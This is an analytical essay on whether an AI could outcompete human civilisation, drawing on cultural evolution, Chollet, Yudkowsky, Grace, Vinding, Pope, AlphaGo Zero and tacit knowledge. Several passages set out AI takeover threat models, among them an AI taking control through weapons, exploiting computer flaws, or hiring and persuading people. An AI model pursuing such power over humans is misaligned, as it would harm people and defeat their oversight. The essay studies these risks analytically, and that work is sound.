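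Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them. For example, grease and ochre on the skin may have protected people from the weather better than clothes did. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which was colder but offered similar food. It had at least twice Tasmania's population, and its people used bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The comparison makes it less likely that climate alone explains Tasmania's simple tools, but the two places differ in many ways besides population. There is also some doubt about what Tasmanians lost, because the fish bones that suggest they once fished may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says his argument does not depend on fishing.

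Krist Vaesen and colleagues reject the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that Henrich's model and a later one based on it link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record.

One disputed condition is the distribution of copying errors. Henrich used the Gumbel distribution, which produces exceptionally good copies much more often than a normal distribution does. Increasing the number of learners from 100 to a million raises the best learner's lead by 7.2 standard deviations under the Gumbel distribution, but by only 2.4 under a normal one. Larger populations therefore have an advantage in both cases, though a much smaller one if errors are normally distributed.

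The model also assumes, unrealistically, that everyone can learn from the single most skilled person. Baldini points out in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* that the model does not separate the size of a population from its density or from the number of people each learner knows. A million people in isolated villages might gain little from their numbers. Henrich does say that *N* is the number of people who learn from each other, which could be smaller than a census count, or larger if neighbouring groups often meet.

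Comparisons between real societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers, however, surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu* found that the risk of food shortage predicts tool complexity better than population density does. The same paper also quotes a review by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Defenders of the hypothesis object that many of these tests counted only people within one language group or territory, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares information.

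There is therefore good evidence that a connected group can keep and improve skills that a smaller one would lose, but much weaker evidence that population size explains what happened in Tasmania or sets a society's level of technology. Contact between populations may matter as much as their size. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models populations that invent things separately and then exchange migrants, who combine the two sets of inventions into new ones. Best-of-*N* calculations miss this gain because neither population's best member had the combined idea.

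### Do humans combine poorly?

Some writers on AI risk think that human groups add much less to individual intelligence than their size suggests. Their favourite example is Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the rest of the world. Anyone could join the world team, which discussed its moves in an online forum, took advice from four strong young players, and decided by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

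Francois Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that no single AI could therefore improve AI the way civilisation does. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, uses the game to answer him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that Kasparov defeated thousands of times as much brain matter as his own, so an AI would not need a thousand times the processing power of one brain to defeat a thousand people. He suggests that human brains combine so inefficiently because speech carries very little information between them. He makes a similar point on Arbital by contrasting Go with aircraft design.

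Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a broader claim in a short reply to Grace, who had rewritten the usual argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". She argued that if the reasoning were sound, it would also show that corporations are likely to take control of the future from humans, which few people believe. Soares answered that humans cannot "stack" into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, giving those corporations the right values would indeed be important. He offered no evidence for this. Grace had anticipated the objection and said that if corporations are harmless because they are not clever enough, anyone making the original argument needs to say how clever an AI must be.

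Kasparov's win against a team of thousands is good evidence that the strength of chess players doesn't add up like that of people pulling a rope. If it did, he would have had almost no chance of winning. But the game provides little evidence of how much stronger he was than the team. Leaving draws aside, he would have beaten an equal opponent half the time, so even if he had been certain to win, his win would have been only twice as likely as in an even match.

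The team could have played much better than any of its members and still lost to Kasparov, so the result also does not show that it gained nothing from working together. Testing that would require comparing the team with its strongest members. An open vote is also a poor way to use expert knowledge, and few companies would choose it for an important decision. Kasparov was among the best of billions of people, and an AI competing with humanity would face such champions too. The team that lost to him was therefore weaker than humanity as a whole.

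Choosing a chess move is close to a best-member task, so the argument from chess does not carry over to specialist tasks. *Differentiating selves facilitates group outcomes* (Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs, 2016) cites the Panama Canal and the Moon landings as achievements of groups. Its review of research found that groups do best when members remain distinct from one another. The canal depended heavily on physical labour, so it is weaker evidence about intelligence. But a Moon landing also required people to solve problems in propulsion, navigation, medicine and computing, and to make the solutions work together. No individual could have done more than a small part of that work.

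Soares's claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that organisations cannot greatly exceed individuals at mental work. It is more plausible for tasks that need one original idea or a single coherent plan. People also specialise partly because each person has time to master only a few subjects. A single AI that had mastered all the specialities could avoid some of the extra effort of dividing the work, because it would not have to explain one specialist's findings to another.

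## The argument that civilisation is a much harder opponent than any person

Groups of specialists with inherited tools can do far more than anyone alone, so a machine that beat every individual might still be a long way from beating humanity. François Chollet, Katja Grace and the philosopher Magnus Vinding have each built an argument on this idea. Chollet argues against a sudden leap in AI ability, Grace against a quick takeover by a slightly superhuman machine, and Vinding against the ape comparison itself. None of them tries to prove that AI dominance is impossible.

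### Chollet's case against a better brain

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* attacks a particular prediction. On that prediction, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until humans were far behind. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI goes through the essay passage by passage. Chollet's argument is roughly this:

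1. What a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing and surroundings as well as its brain.
2. Most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the rest of civilisation.
3. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore gain little.
4. It has taken billions of people thousands of years to get close to building human-level AI, so no single AI could build a much better one by itself.
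5. Civilisation as a whole will go on improving AI, at the roughly steady pace at which science has advanced.

For evidence, Chollet points to children who grew up in the wild and could not learn language when they returned to society. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He also argues that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they mostly live ordinary lives. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

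Yudkowsky asks why the same reasoning would not show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, but humans have walked on the Moon and even the cleverest chimpanzees never built a rocket.

Chollet could answer that humans also went without rockets for nearly all of the 200,000 years they have existed. A better brain made the Moon landings possible, but civilisation had to develop first. The chimpanzee example therefore shows that a better brain can eventually lead to enormous power, but not that this happens quickly or against opponents who already have a civilisation.

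The example is a stronger objection to the third premise. No chimpanzee could take the place of Bob, Grace's average American, so how much a mind gains from civilisation must depend partly on the mind. A machine that was better than people at using books, computers and scientific methods might therefore gain much more than they do from the same surroundings.

The evidence about clever people is also limited, because people differ so little from one another. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. He argues from genetics that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal in a species. If a mental ability needs ten inherited parts and half the population has each part, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Even a genius would therefore have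 roughly the same machinery as everyone else. If so, we can learn little from the lives of geniuses about a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, though they are still relevant to a machine only slightly cleverer than the best people.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) takes a position between the two in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He agrees with Chollet that the individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. But he says that anyone who could simulate average humans in greater numbers and at greater speed would speed up scientific discovery. Barak thus accepts Chollet's view that progress comes mostly from civilisation, but drops the assumption that only humans can make up a civilisation.

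### What AlphaGo Zero learned in three days

Yudkowsky's main example of a machine overtaking civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. Human players have built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years, and Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent enough of it alone to beat a low-ranking professional. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it learned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017):

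1. The program began with a neural network that had random settings, so it played random moves against itself.
2. Before each move, it used the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulations. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen unaided.
3. When the game ended, the program scored it as a win for one side and a loss for the other.
4. Training then adjusted the network so that it came closer to predicting both the moves the search had chosen and the winner.
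5. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle began again.

After teaching itself Go for 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on records of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was defeating it within a day, so relying on human tradition would have held AlphaGo Zero back. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

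This refutes any general rule that a single system cannot surpass what civilisation has achieved in a subject. But AlphaGo Zero had at least as much experience as civilisation. Silver and colleagues say that humans learned Go from millions of games, and the program played 4.9 million in those three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many.

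The program could practise so fast because Go has a perfect simulator. Its designers gave it exact knowledge of the rules, so it could work out what position would follow any series of moves. No game could last longer than 722 moves, and the final score showed who had won. Most of the world has no such simulator. If another subject also took 4.9 million trials to master, and a thousand could run at a time, learning it would take 4,900 rounds of trials.

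| Trial | Time for each | Time for all |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a piece of software | 1 minute | 3.4 days |
| Running a laboratory test | 1 day | 13 years |
| Growing a crop | 6 months | 2,450 years |

These figures are illustrative. A better learner would need fewer trials, and an AI could start from results people have already recorded. Yudkowsky rightly says that even if learning requires some experience, it may not require much.

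Still, David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, later acknowledged the difficulty. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton say that agents of this kind did not move from simulation to reality because simulations offer closed problems with precisely defined rewards. Silver and Sutton nevertheless expect new agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also expect real-world constraints such as medical studies to slow progress. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) says that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, is slow and tedious enough on a real system that it is often worth building a simulator first, though standard simulators are often far removed from a particular application.

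AlphaGo Zero is therefore a good guide to subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers in seconds, but a poor guide to medicine or politics, where the answer may take years to arrive and people may disagree about what it was.

### Would research speed up?

AI research itself falls between these cases. Many experiments run entirely on computers, but the large ones take time. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000, which would still be dramatic. If *w* is the share of research time that nobody can shorten, and everything else goes *s* times faster, the overall gain is

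1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*).

With *s* at 1,000, *w* must be only about 2% for a 50-fold gain. If *w* were 20%, research would go only five times faster, and thinking even faster would not noticeably help. Chollet is right that other parts of a system become bottlenecks when one part improves. His argument depends on how large those bottlenecks are and whether a clever researcher can find ways round them. Yudkowsky expects that one often could, and notes that the world economy keeps growing because people have bypassed one shortage after another.

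The two also disagree about how fast civilisation has been improving. Chollet says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that medicine has progressed linearly for decades. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a unified AI. He also cites the exponential growth of world economic output against the wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice. Barak thinks science has accelerated, because each discovery provides tools for the next. Chollet and Yudkowsky could both be partly right, since economic output and scientific discovery are different things. Steady progress by human scientists would also be weak evidence of how fast AI researchers would progress, because they could copy what they had learned instead of spending decades in education.

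Chollet has since offered another reason to expect limits. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value. On this view, increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, any improvement is marginal. The post disputes the comparison but agrees that returns diminish near an optimum. However, Chollet treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence. Even if humans are close to the optimum, a machine could have far more of both, and one that thought no better than a human but a thousand times faster would still be a formidable opponent.

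### Grace and the hundred thousand workers

Grace's argument depends less on what intelligence is and more on how many people it takes to do anything impressive:

1. Modern humans get most of their power from a shared stock of technology that huge numbers of people have produced.
2. Any one person, even a genius, adds almost nothing to that stock.
3. An AI twice as clever as any human would add perhaps twice as much, which is still almost nothing.
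4. It could therefore earn a larger share of existing technology, but it could not make much better technology for itself.

Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. By her estimate, it took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously intelligent mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. She allows that it might have taken twice as many person-years without certain individuals, but she suspects that they were mainly the people running it. She estimates that anyone who expects better weapons from a machine somewhat cleverer than one person is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

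If the project took three years, it used 300,000 person-years of work. A machine that did the work of ten people would need 30,000 years to match that. The argument is convincing for one such machine, but it depends on there being only one or a few, because ten thousand of them could replace the whole workforce.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Far fewer people designed the bomb, so an AI competing with the designers would have to match the work of many fewer than a hundred thousand people. But even a perfect design would have been useless without the plants. To build them and produce the weapon, the AI would need robots, money or willing people.

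Yudkowsky calls it obviously false that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that works hard on it, because the computer Deep Blue had already beaten the best human players at chess. Grace accepts such exceptions, since her claim is about work that many people can share, which choosing a chess move is not. The disagreement is then about which sort of work would let an AI take control. Designing and manufacturing new weapons looks more like the Manhattan Project, where many people shared the work, but finding a fatal mistake in a computer system, or a strategy nobody has thought to guard against, may be more like chess.

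Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI able to design working proteins to order could build its own biological machinery and would no longer need most of what the economy produces. Grace's argument would then not apply to it. But this assumes that the designs would work with little testing and that somebody would make the first ones, so the AI would face the difficulty earlier rather than avoid it.

Grace concedes that AI may still be well placed to compete, because her best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, though they would still need access to make use of this. She suggests looking at the total amount of new mental work. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day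 civilisations. Her argument does not address how long it would take to go from the first level to the second.

### Vinding on the steps that happen once

Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees was of a kind that can occur only once:

1. Modern humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language, which can express complex ideas, and technology that improves from one generation to the next.
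2. In both cases, humans went from having nothing to having something, which Vinding calls a "zero-to-one" difference.
3. An AI could improve on human language, science and technology, but humans already have them.
4. AI will therefore not stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.

Going from no physics to a theory that predicts the motion of the planets was an enormous change, whereas a better theory would refine predictions that are already accurate. Biologists can discover evolution only once. Chimpanzees get energy only by digesting food, while humans harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and any further increase would just be more of the same. Vinding also stresses that these changes came long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The earliest humans could probably have learned modern science if someone had taught them, so the gap grew mostly through culture.

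Research on animal culture suggests that chimpanzees may already have a little cumulative culture. If so, humans went from having almost none to having a great deal, rather than starting from zero. The change was still vast, and AI still could not gain the same advantage over humans, because humans already have cumulative culture.

Vinding also concludes that people could understand future machines to some extent. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that such machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson argues that, unlike goldfish, which cannot think abstractly at all, humans have sciences of computation, minds and behaviour that apply to minds much cleverer than their own. The writer Ramez Naam makes the same point about a computer the size of a solar system. Physics limits how much it could calculate, and game theory partly describes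 how its parts would compete.

These are good reasons to think that humans could understand a superior AI in general terms, but competing with it would require more than that. A beginner at chess knows the rules and what the opponent wants, but still cannot foresee the winning move.

### How far above humans is the ceiling?

Chess also provides Vinding's main evidence that human ability covers a wide range and approaches the limit of what is possible. Players have Elo ratings, which predict how a game will go from the difference between two players' scores. If one player is *d* points below the other, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

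1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. Vinding gives ratings of about 300 for a beginner, 2000 to 2199 for an expert, and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any human has reached. He cites estimates that a perfect machine would be at around 3600.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Difference | Weaker player's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen (2882) | 2,582 | 1 in 2.9 million |
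| Expert (2100) | Carlsen (2882) | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen (2882) | Perfect machine (3600) | 718 | 1.6% |

On these figures, the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. This counts against the view that human intelligence spans a tiny range far below what machines could reach, and against Yudkowsky's claim that people are all nearly alike. Even if people share the same mental machinery, they can differ greatly in what they do with it.

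But in the last row of the table, Carlsen is near the ceiling and would still almost always lose. Grace notes that in competitive tasks the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's, so a small lead can be worth a great deal. A low ceiling can therefore limit how far AI surpasses humans without limiting how often it wins.

Chess is also not typical of every subject, as Vinding accepts. In Silver and colleagues' ratings for Go, AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, scored 3,739. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, scored 5,185. By the same formula, AlphaGo Lee could expect to score about one point in 4,100 games against it. Go therefore left far more room for improvement beyond the best humans than Vinding's figures suggest for chess. Nobody knows whether science, strategy or persuasion is more like chess or Go in this respect.

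The main objection to Vinding is that a gap in power can be overwhelming even if it involves no new zero-to-one step. The people of 1517 had language, writing and improving technology, so by his standard they had already taken both steps. Yudkowsky imagines showing one of them the design of an air conditioner. They could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. Few people would give the armies of 1517 much chance against those of 2017. That difference came from five centuries of work by a whole civilisation, which fits what Chollet and Grace say about the source of human power. But the example also shows that AI need not be weak even if it takes no new zero-to-one step.

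AI may also have abilities that humans never had. Every human child has to start learning from the beginning, whereas a trained AI can be copied along with what it knows. Evans and colleagues describe AI agents that split into several copies, give each a different task and then combine the results. No human organisation has been able to copy its employees. Nobody knows whether this will prove as important as language, but Vinding's argument cannot rule it out, since it concerns only the two steps that humans have already taken.

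### The position in 2026

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, make the broadest version of this argument in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026). They call it a category error to compare AI with individual people, and argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. AI systems, they say, process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. These systems also learn from a narrow sample of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The researchers regard the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence as more hype than insight until machines can take part in collective thinking.

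They are right that beating individuals in exams does not amount to surpassing humanity. Their statement that studies consistently show groups outperforming their most capable members is too strong, since the groups in the room-assignment experiments found no better solutions than the best individual. Their weakest premise is that AI works in isolation. Developers already run agents in teams that divide up a task, check each other's work and combine the results. This may not be cooperation in the full human sense, but the outcome of a contest would depend on what the teams achieved.

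Evans and colleagues hold nearly the same view of intelligence but expect a very different outcome. They say that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. They expect the next leap to come the same way, from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents, so most of the minds involved would not be human.

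Earlier work by some of the same researchers found something like a group even inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking before they answer, produced internal debates in which they questioned and corrected their reasoning from different viewpoints. Training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to produce these debates, and encouraging them further made the models more accurate. So even if good reasoning is always a social process, humans won't necessarily stay ahead at it.

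Evans and colleagues use their account to argue against the idea of a single godlike machine, and they expect people to remain part of the mixture. The first conclusion follows fairly well from their history. The second depends on the institutions they want people to build, because humans could in principle have little say in a society made up mostly of AI agents.

### One system, a far better system, or many

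The premises behind these arguments do not all fail for the same kind of AI. The table considers each premise for three kinds: one slightly better than the best humans, one vastly better, and a very large number of systems each at about the level of a human expert.

| Premise | One slightly superhuman system | One vastly superior system | Very many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation contributes more than any one brain (Chollet) | Holds | Uncertain, since a better mind may get more out of civilisation | Holds, but the systems could form a civilisation themselves |
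| One mind cannot do the work of 100,000 (Grace) | Holds for work that people can divide | Weaker the faster and more versatile the mind is | No longer relevant |
| Much learning has to wait for the physical world | Holds | Holds in part, since it may need fewer experiments | Holds in part, since they can run many experiments at once |
| The first steps to language and technology cannot recur (Vinding) | Holds | Holds, but a different gap could be as decisive | Holds, but a different gap could be as decisive |

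The arguments are strong when applied to the single slightly superhuman system, except on tasks where one excellent idea is enough. But that system may be the least realistic of the three, because its developer would have commercial reasons to run many copies and to train a better one. Chollet's and Grace's arguments would then apply to a stage in AI development, and how long that stage lasted would matter more than the size of the gap between one mind and a civilisation.

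The abilities of a single, vastly superior mind are harder to judge than those of a large population of AI systems, because no such mind has ever existed. AlphaGo Zero shows what one can look like within a game, but nobody knows how much of the real world could be mastered in the same way. Human civilisation already shows what large numbers of connected minds can do, so stronger evidence of its power is also a stronger reason to take a rival population of AI systems seriously.

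Of the limits on AI, the need to wait for physical processes holds up best at every scale. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand drugs at once, but none can find out in a week what a drug does to patients over five years. This limits AI and human progress in the same way. An AI could gain the upper hand without completing all of science, as long as it was further ahead than its opponents when the contest came. Slow experiments would therefore protect people mainly by giving them time to notice what was happening and respond.

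## Whether AI inherits the culture it would compete with

Apes cannot learn from human writing, but developers train AI largely on it. An AI trained this way starts with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. People still have that knowledge too, so it is not obvious that inheriting it puts the AI ahead.

### Learning from almost every author

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in culture in two stages. In the first, the developer gives it an enormous amount of text and has it predict each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make the word that came next in the text more likely. To predict well, the model has to learn more than grammar. Some knowledge of surgery helps it predict the next word of a surgeon's notes, and some knowledge of mathematics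 helps with the last line of a proof. In the second stage, the model practises tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. People or other programs score its attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system trained to imitate people need not be limited to what people can do, because it learns from many people rather than one. Developers train it on almost all sources of written text, along with images and video, and it learns to continue each text as that kind of author would. One system therefore acquires some of what lawyers, chemists and beekeepers know.

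An AI model can be trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in 60 years. A model trained on ten trillion words would take in more than 3,000 times as much. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI could use this breadth of knowledge to make plans that no one person could make, and carry them out quickly with software tools.

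A model that was only as good as the average author in each field would know more than anyone alive, but it would still lose to a specialist on the specialist's own subject. It would also inherit people's mistakes. As Bengio and colleagues point out, training text contains false statements, and learning to predict what people would say does not teach a model whether it is true.

### What people never wrote down

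Text is only part of what people pass on. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* observes that most text is written by adults for other adults, whereas children also learn from gestures, tone of voice and what is happening around them. Training on video and sound supplies some of these cues. Tacit knowledge is harder to recover, because even the people who have it may not realise what they know.

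The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case in the early 1970s, when he followed physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. Collins writes in *The TEA Set* (1974) that the laser was small and fairly cheap, and that anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The journals explained its construction well. Yet Collins says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that everyone who worked from articles alone failed, ending up with something that looked like a laser but would not produce a beam.

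The trouble was the length of a wire. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to an electrode at the top of the laser. The capacitor was large and heavy, so people naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire between them too long. The laser needed sudden changes in current, which a long wire resists. Physicists who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. They could succeed by copying the frame without knowing why it mattered, as people often do when they learn a technique from others.

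Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

However, once somebody had understood the problem with the wire, it took only a few sentences to explain, and an AI can now learn it from the interview. Some tacit knowledge is therefore just knowledge that nobody has written down yet. In 1974, Collins made the stronger claim that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to spell out. His example was the letter *x* in algebra, which means the same in chalk as in print but something different in the next problem. A list of all such rules would never end.

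Language models nevertheless use *x* correctly. Nobody gave them the list, and they learned from many examples, much as students do. An AI can therefore learn a rule that nobody could state, if people's use of it has left enough traces in text, images or recordings. It will have more difficulty learning skills that leave few traces, such as telling by feel that a valve is about to stick.

People also acquire habits by taking part in a community. According to an article in Physics World, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think the highest level of expertise lies beyond the written word. Graduate students absorb it through a kind of apprenticeship. Other know-how is built into equipment. A factory's machines may work well because technicians have adjusted them for years, and an AI that had read every manual would still not have the machines.

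### How much of the gap AI has closed

AI has done well on written questions about tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The questions were meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. In mid-2025, AI therefore outscored most individual experts on this test, but not experts working by consensus.

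*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on changes to real laboratory procedures, also finds a weakness here. Models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, and worse where the task called for tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. The researchers based this explanation on an informal review of the failures, so it is plausible but has not been measured.

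Describing a skill may not be enough to teach it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI. Those with AI got further through the procedures but were not significantly more likely to finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are easier to show than to describe. The trial tested how well mid-2025 models helped beginners, so it does not show what a newer AI could do with its own cameras and robots.

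AI can also help turn tacit knowledge into written knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model put into words what expert tutors do when a student makes a mistake. The researchers gave novice tutors different versions of this guidance and compared how useful and caring their replies to students were. According to the paper, the model explained the experts' skill better than the experts did. Unlike most manual work, though, tutoring conversations leave a full written record.

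An AI that lacked some know-how could also hire people who have it, or persuade them to help. It would then depend on their cooperation, at least until it learned the skill or built machines that could do the work.

### Pope's one-time gain

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that if AI inherits most of human culture, the main reason to expect it to leap ahead as humans leapt ahead of other apes disappears. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once, while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite human evolution, because humans went from stone tools to Moon landings with little change in their brains.

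Pope's explanation of that leap begins with how much other animals waste. An animal learns throughout its life, but in his account nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. Humans found a way to pass some of it on through culture. He estimates the effect as follows:

1. A brain makes at least two small updates a second to what it has learned.
2. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates.
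3. Evolution makes only one update per generation, by slightly changing which genes are common.
4. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The figure is very rough. Culture would be about 1,200 times faster if only one part in a million survived, and barely faster if one part in a billion did. The calculation also treats a small change in one brain as equal to a genetic change across a species, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. Still, people have almost certainly changed their way of life far faster than genes could have.

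When animals started to pass on what they had learned, they kept an enormous amount of learning that had previously gone to waste. Pope regards this as a gain that can happen only once. AI developers avoid such waste by putting most of their computing power into training one large model that keeps what it learns, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much as the final training run.

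If this argument is right, AI has already had its boost from culture, and no comparable boost is still to come. Vinding reached a similar conclusion by arguing that language and cumulative technology can appear only once. Pope's argument is more informative about AI, because Pope explains where the earlier gain came from and why developers have already used it.

He does not rule out rapid progress. AI might speed up AI research or seek out new data to train on, and either process could be self-reinforcing. But he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans, because neither would suddenly make such a large unused resource available. He also thinks an AI would struggle to master a new field without new data from it.

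### Two objections from evolution and evidence

Jan Kulveit, who researches AI safety, doubts Pope's historical account. Other animals do pass on some of what they learn, as chimpanzees' traditions show, and they affect the next generation in other ways, such as through the dams that beavers leave behind. About a tenth of the nerve cells in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as evidence that apes and monkeys could already learn a great deal by imitation. He asks why evolution had not already led animals to pass on more, if doing so was so valuable and easy.

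Kulveit suggests that something else changed, perhaps when ideas began to spread from mind to mind faster than they died out. Culture then became a second kind of evolution, in which people tried out many practices at once and came upon fire, complex language and the division of labour. On this account, the discoveries mattered, rather than how much information parents could pass to children. He compares this to finding a short magic spell that makes people far more powerful. Nobody would need more memory to use it, but somebody would have to find it first.

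Another participant in the debate answered that none of these animal channels could carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit replied that this supports his case, because language is the kind of innovation that can appear suddenly and make many others possible.

It is hard to settle which of them is right because the events left so little evidence. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, long after people could teach one another complicated skills, so being able to pass on knowledge was clearly not enough to produce rapid progress. Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the human leap well enough to rule out a similar sudden leap by AI, though he does not claim to know that one will happen.

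The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Pope, argues that humanity's sudden rise is at least slight evidence against gradual progress in AI, even if the exact cause of that rise does not apply to AI. His reason is that if humans had reached their present abilities through millions of years of steady progress, people would surely have counted that as a reason to expect gradual progress from AI.

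Mowshowitz also argues that the cause may well apply to AI. When AI improves how developers train AI, it does something like what people did when they worked out how to teach others, and creating new training data is something like writing textbooks. He asks why AI systems as good as human researchers, but faster and running in many copies, would not speed up research enormously.

Mowshowitz is right that we can learn from a case even if its mechanism doesn't recur exactly. But his second argument rests on what AI researchers could do, so it would be just as strong if humans had evolved gradually. Pope's case against a repeat of the same gain therefore holds up better than the claim in his title that evolution provides no evidence at all.

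### A library that early humans did not have

A reader of Pope's essay suggested that AI might gain more from culture than early humans did, because people have now stored so much knowledge that an AI could draw on all at once. The first people with culture had little to inherit, and each generation had to wait for the next discovery. An AI that understood what it read well enough could in principle benefit from centuries of science in a short time.

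The same reader supposes that a mind needs a certain level of judgement before it can make much use of existing knowledge. If the mind of a twelve-year-old were copied into a computer and the copies had 1,000 years to read the whole internet, they might produce nothing useful, because they would not know what to look for or how to divide the work. Copies of a nineteen-year-old might fail too, but they would have some chance of producing a great deal. A modest improvement in judgement could therefore greatly increase what a system gets from the same material.

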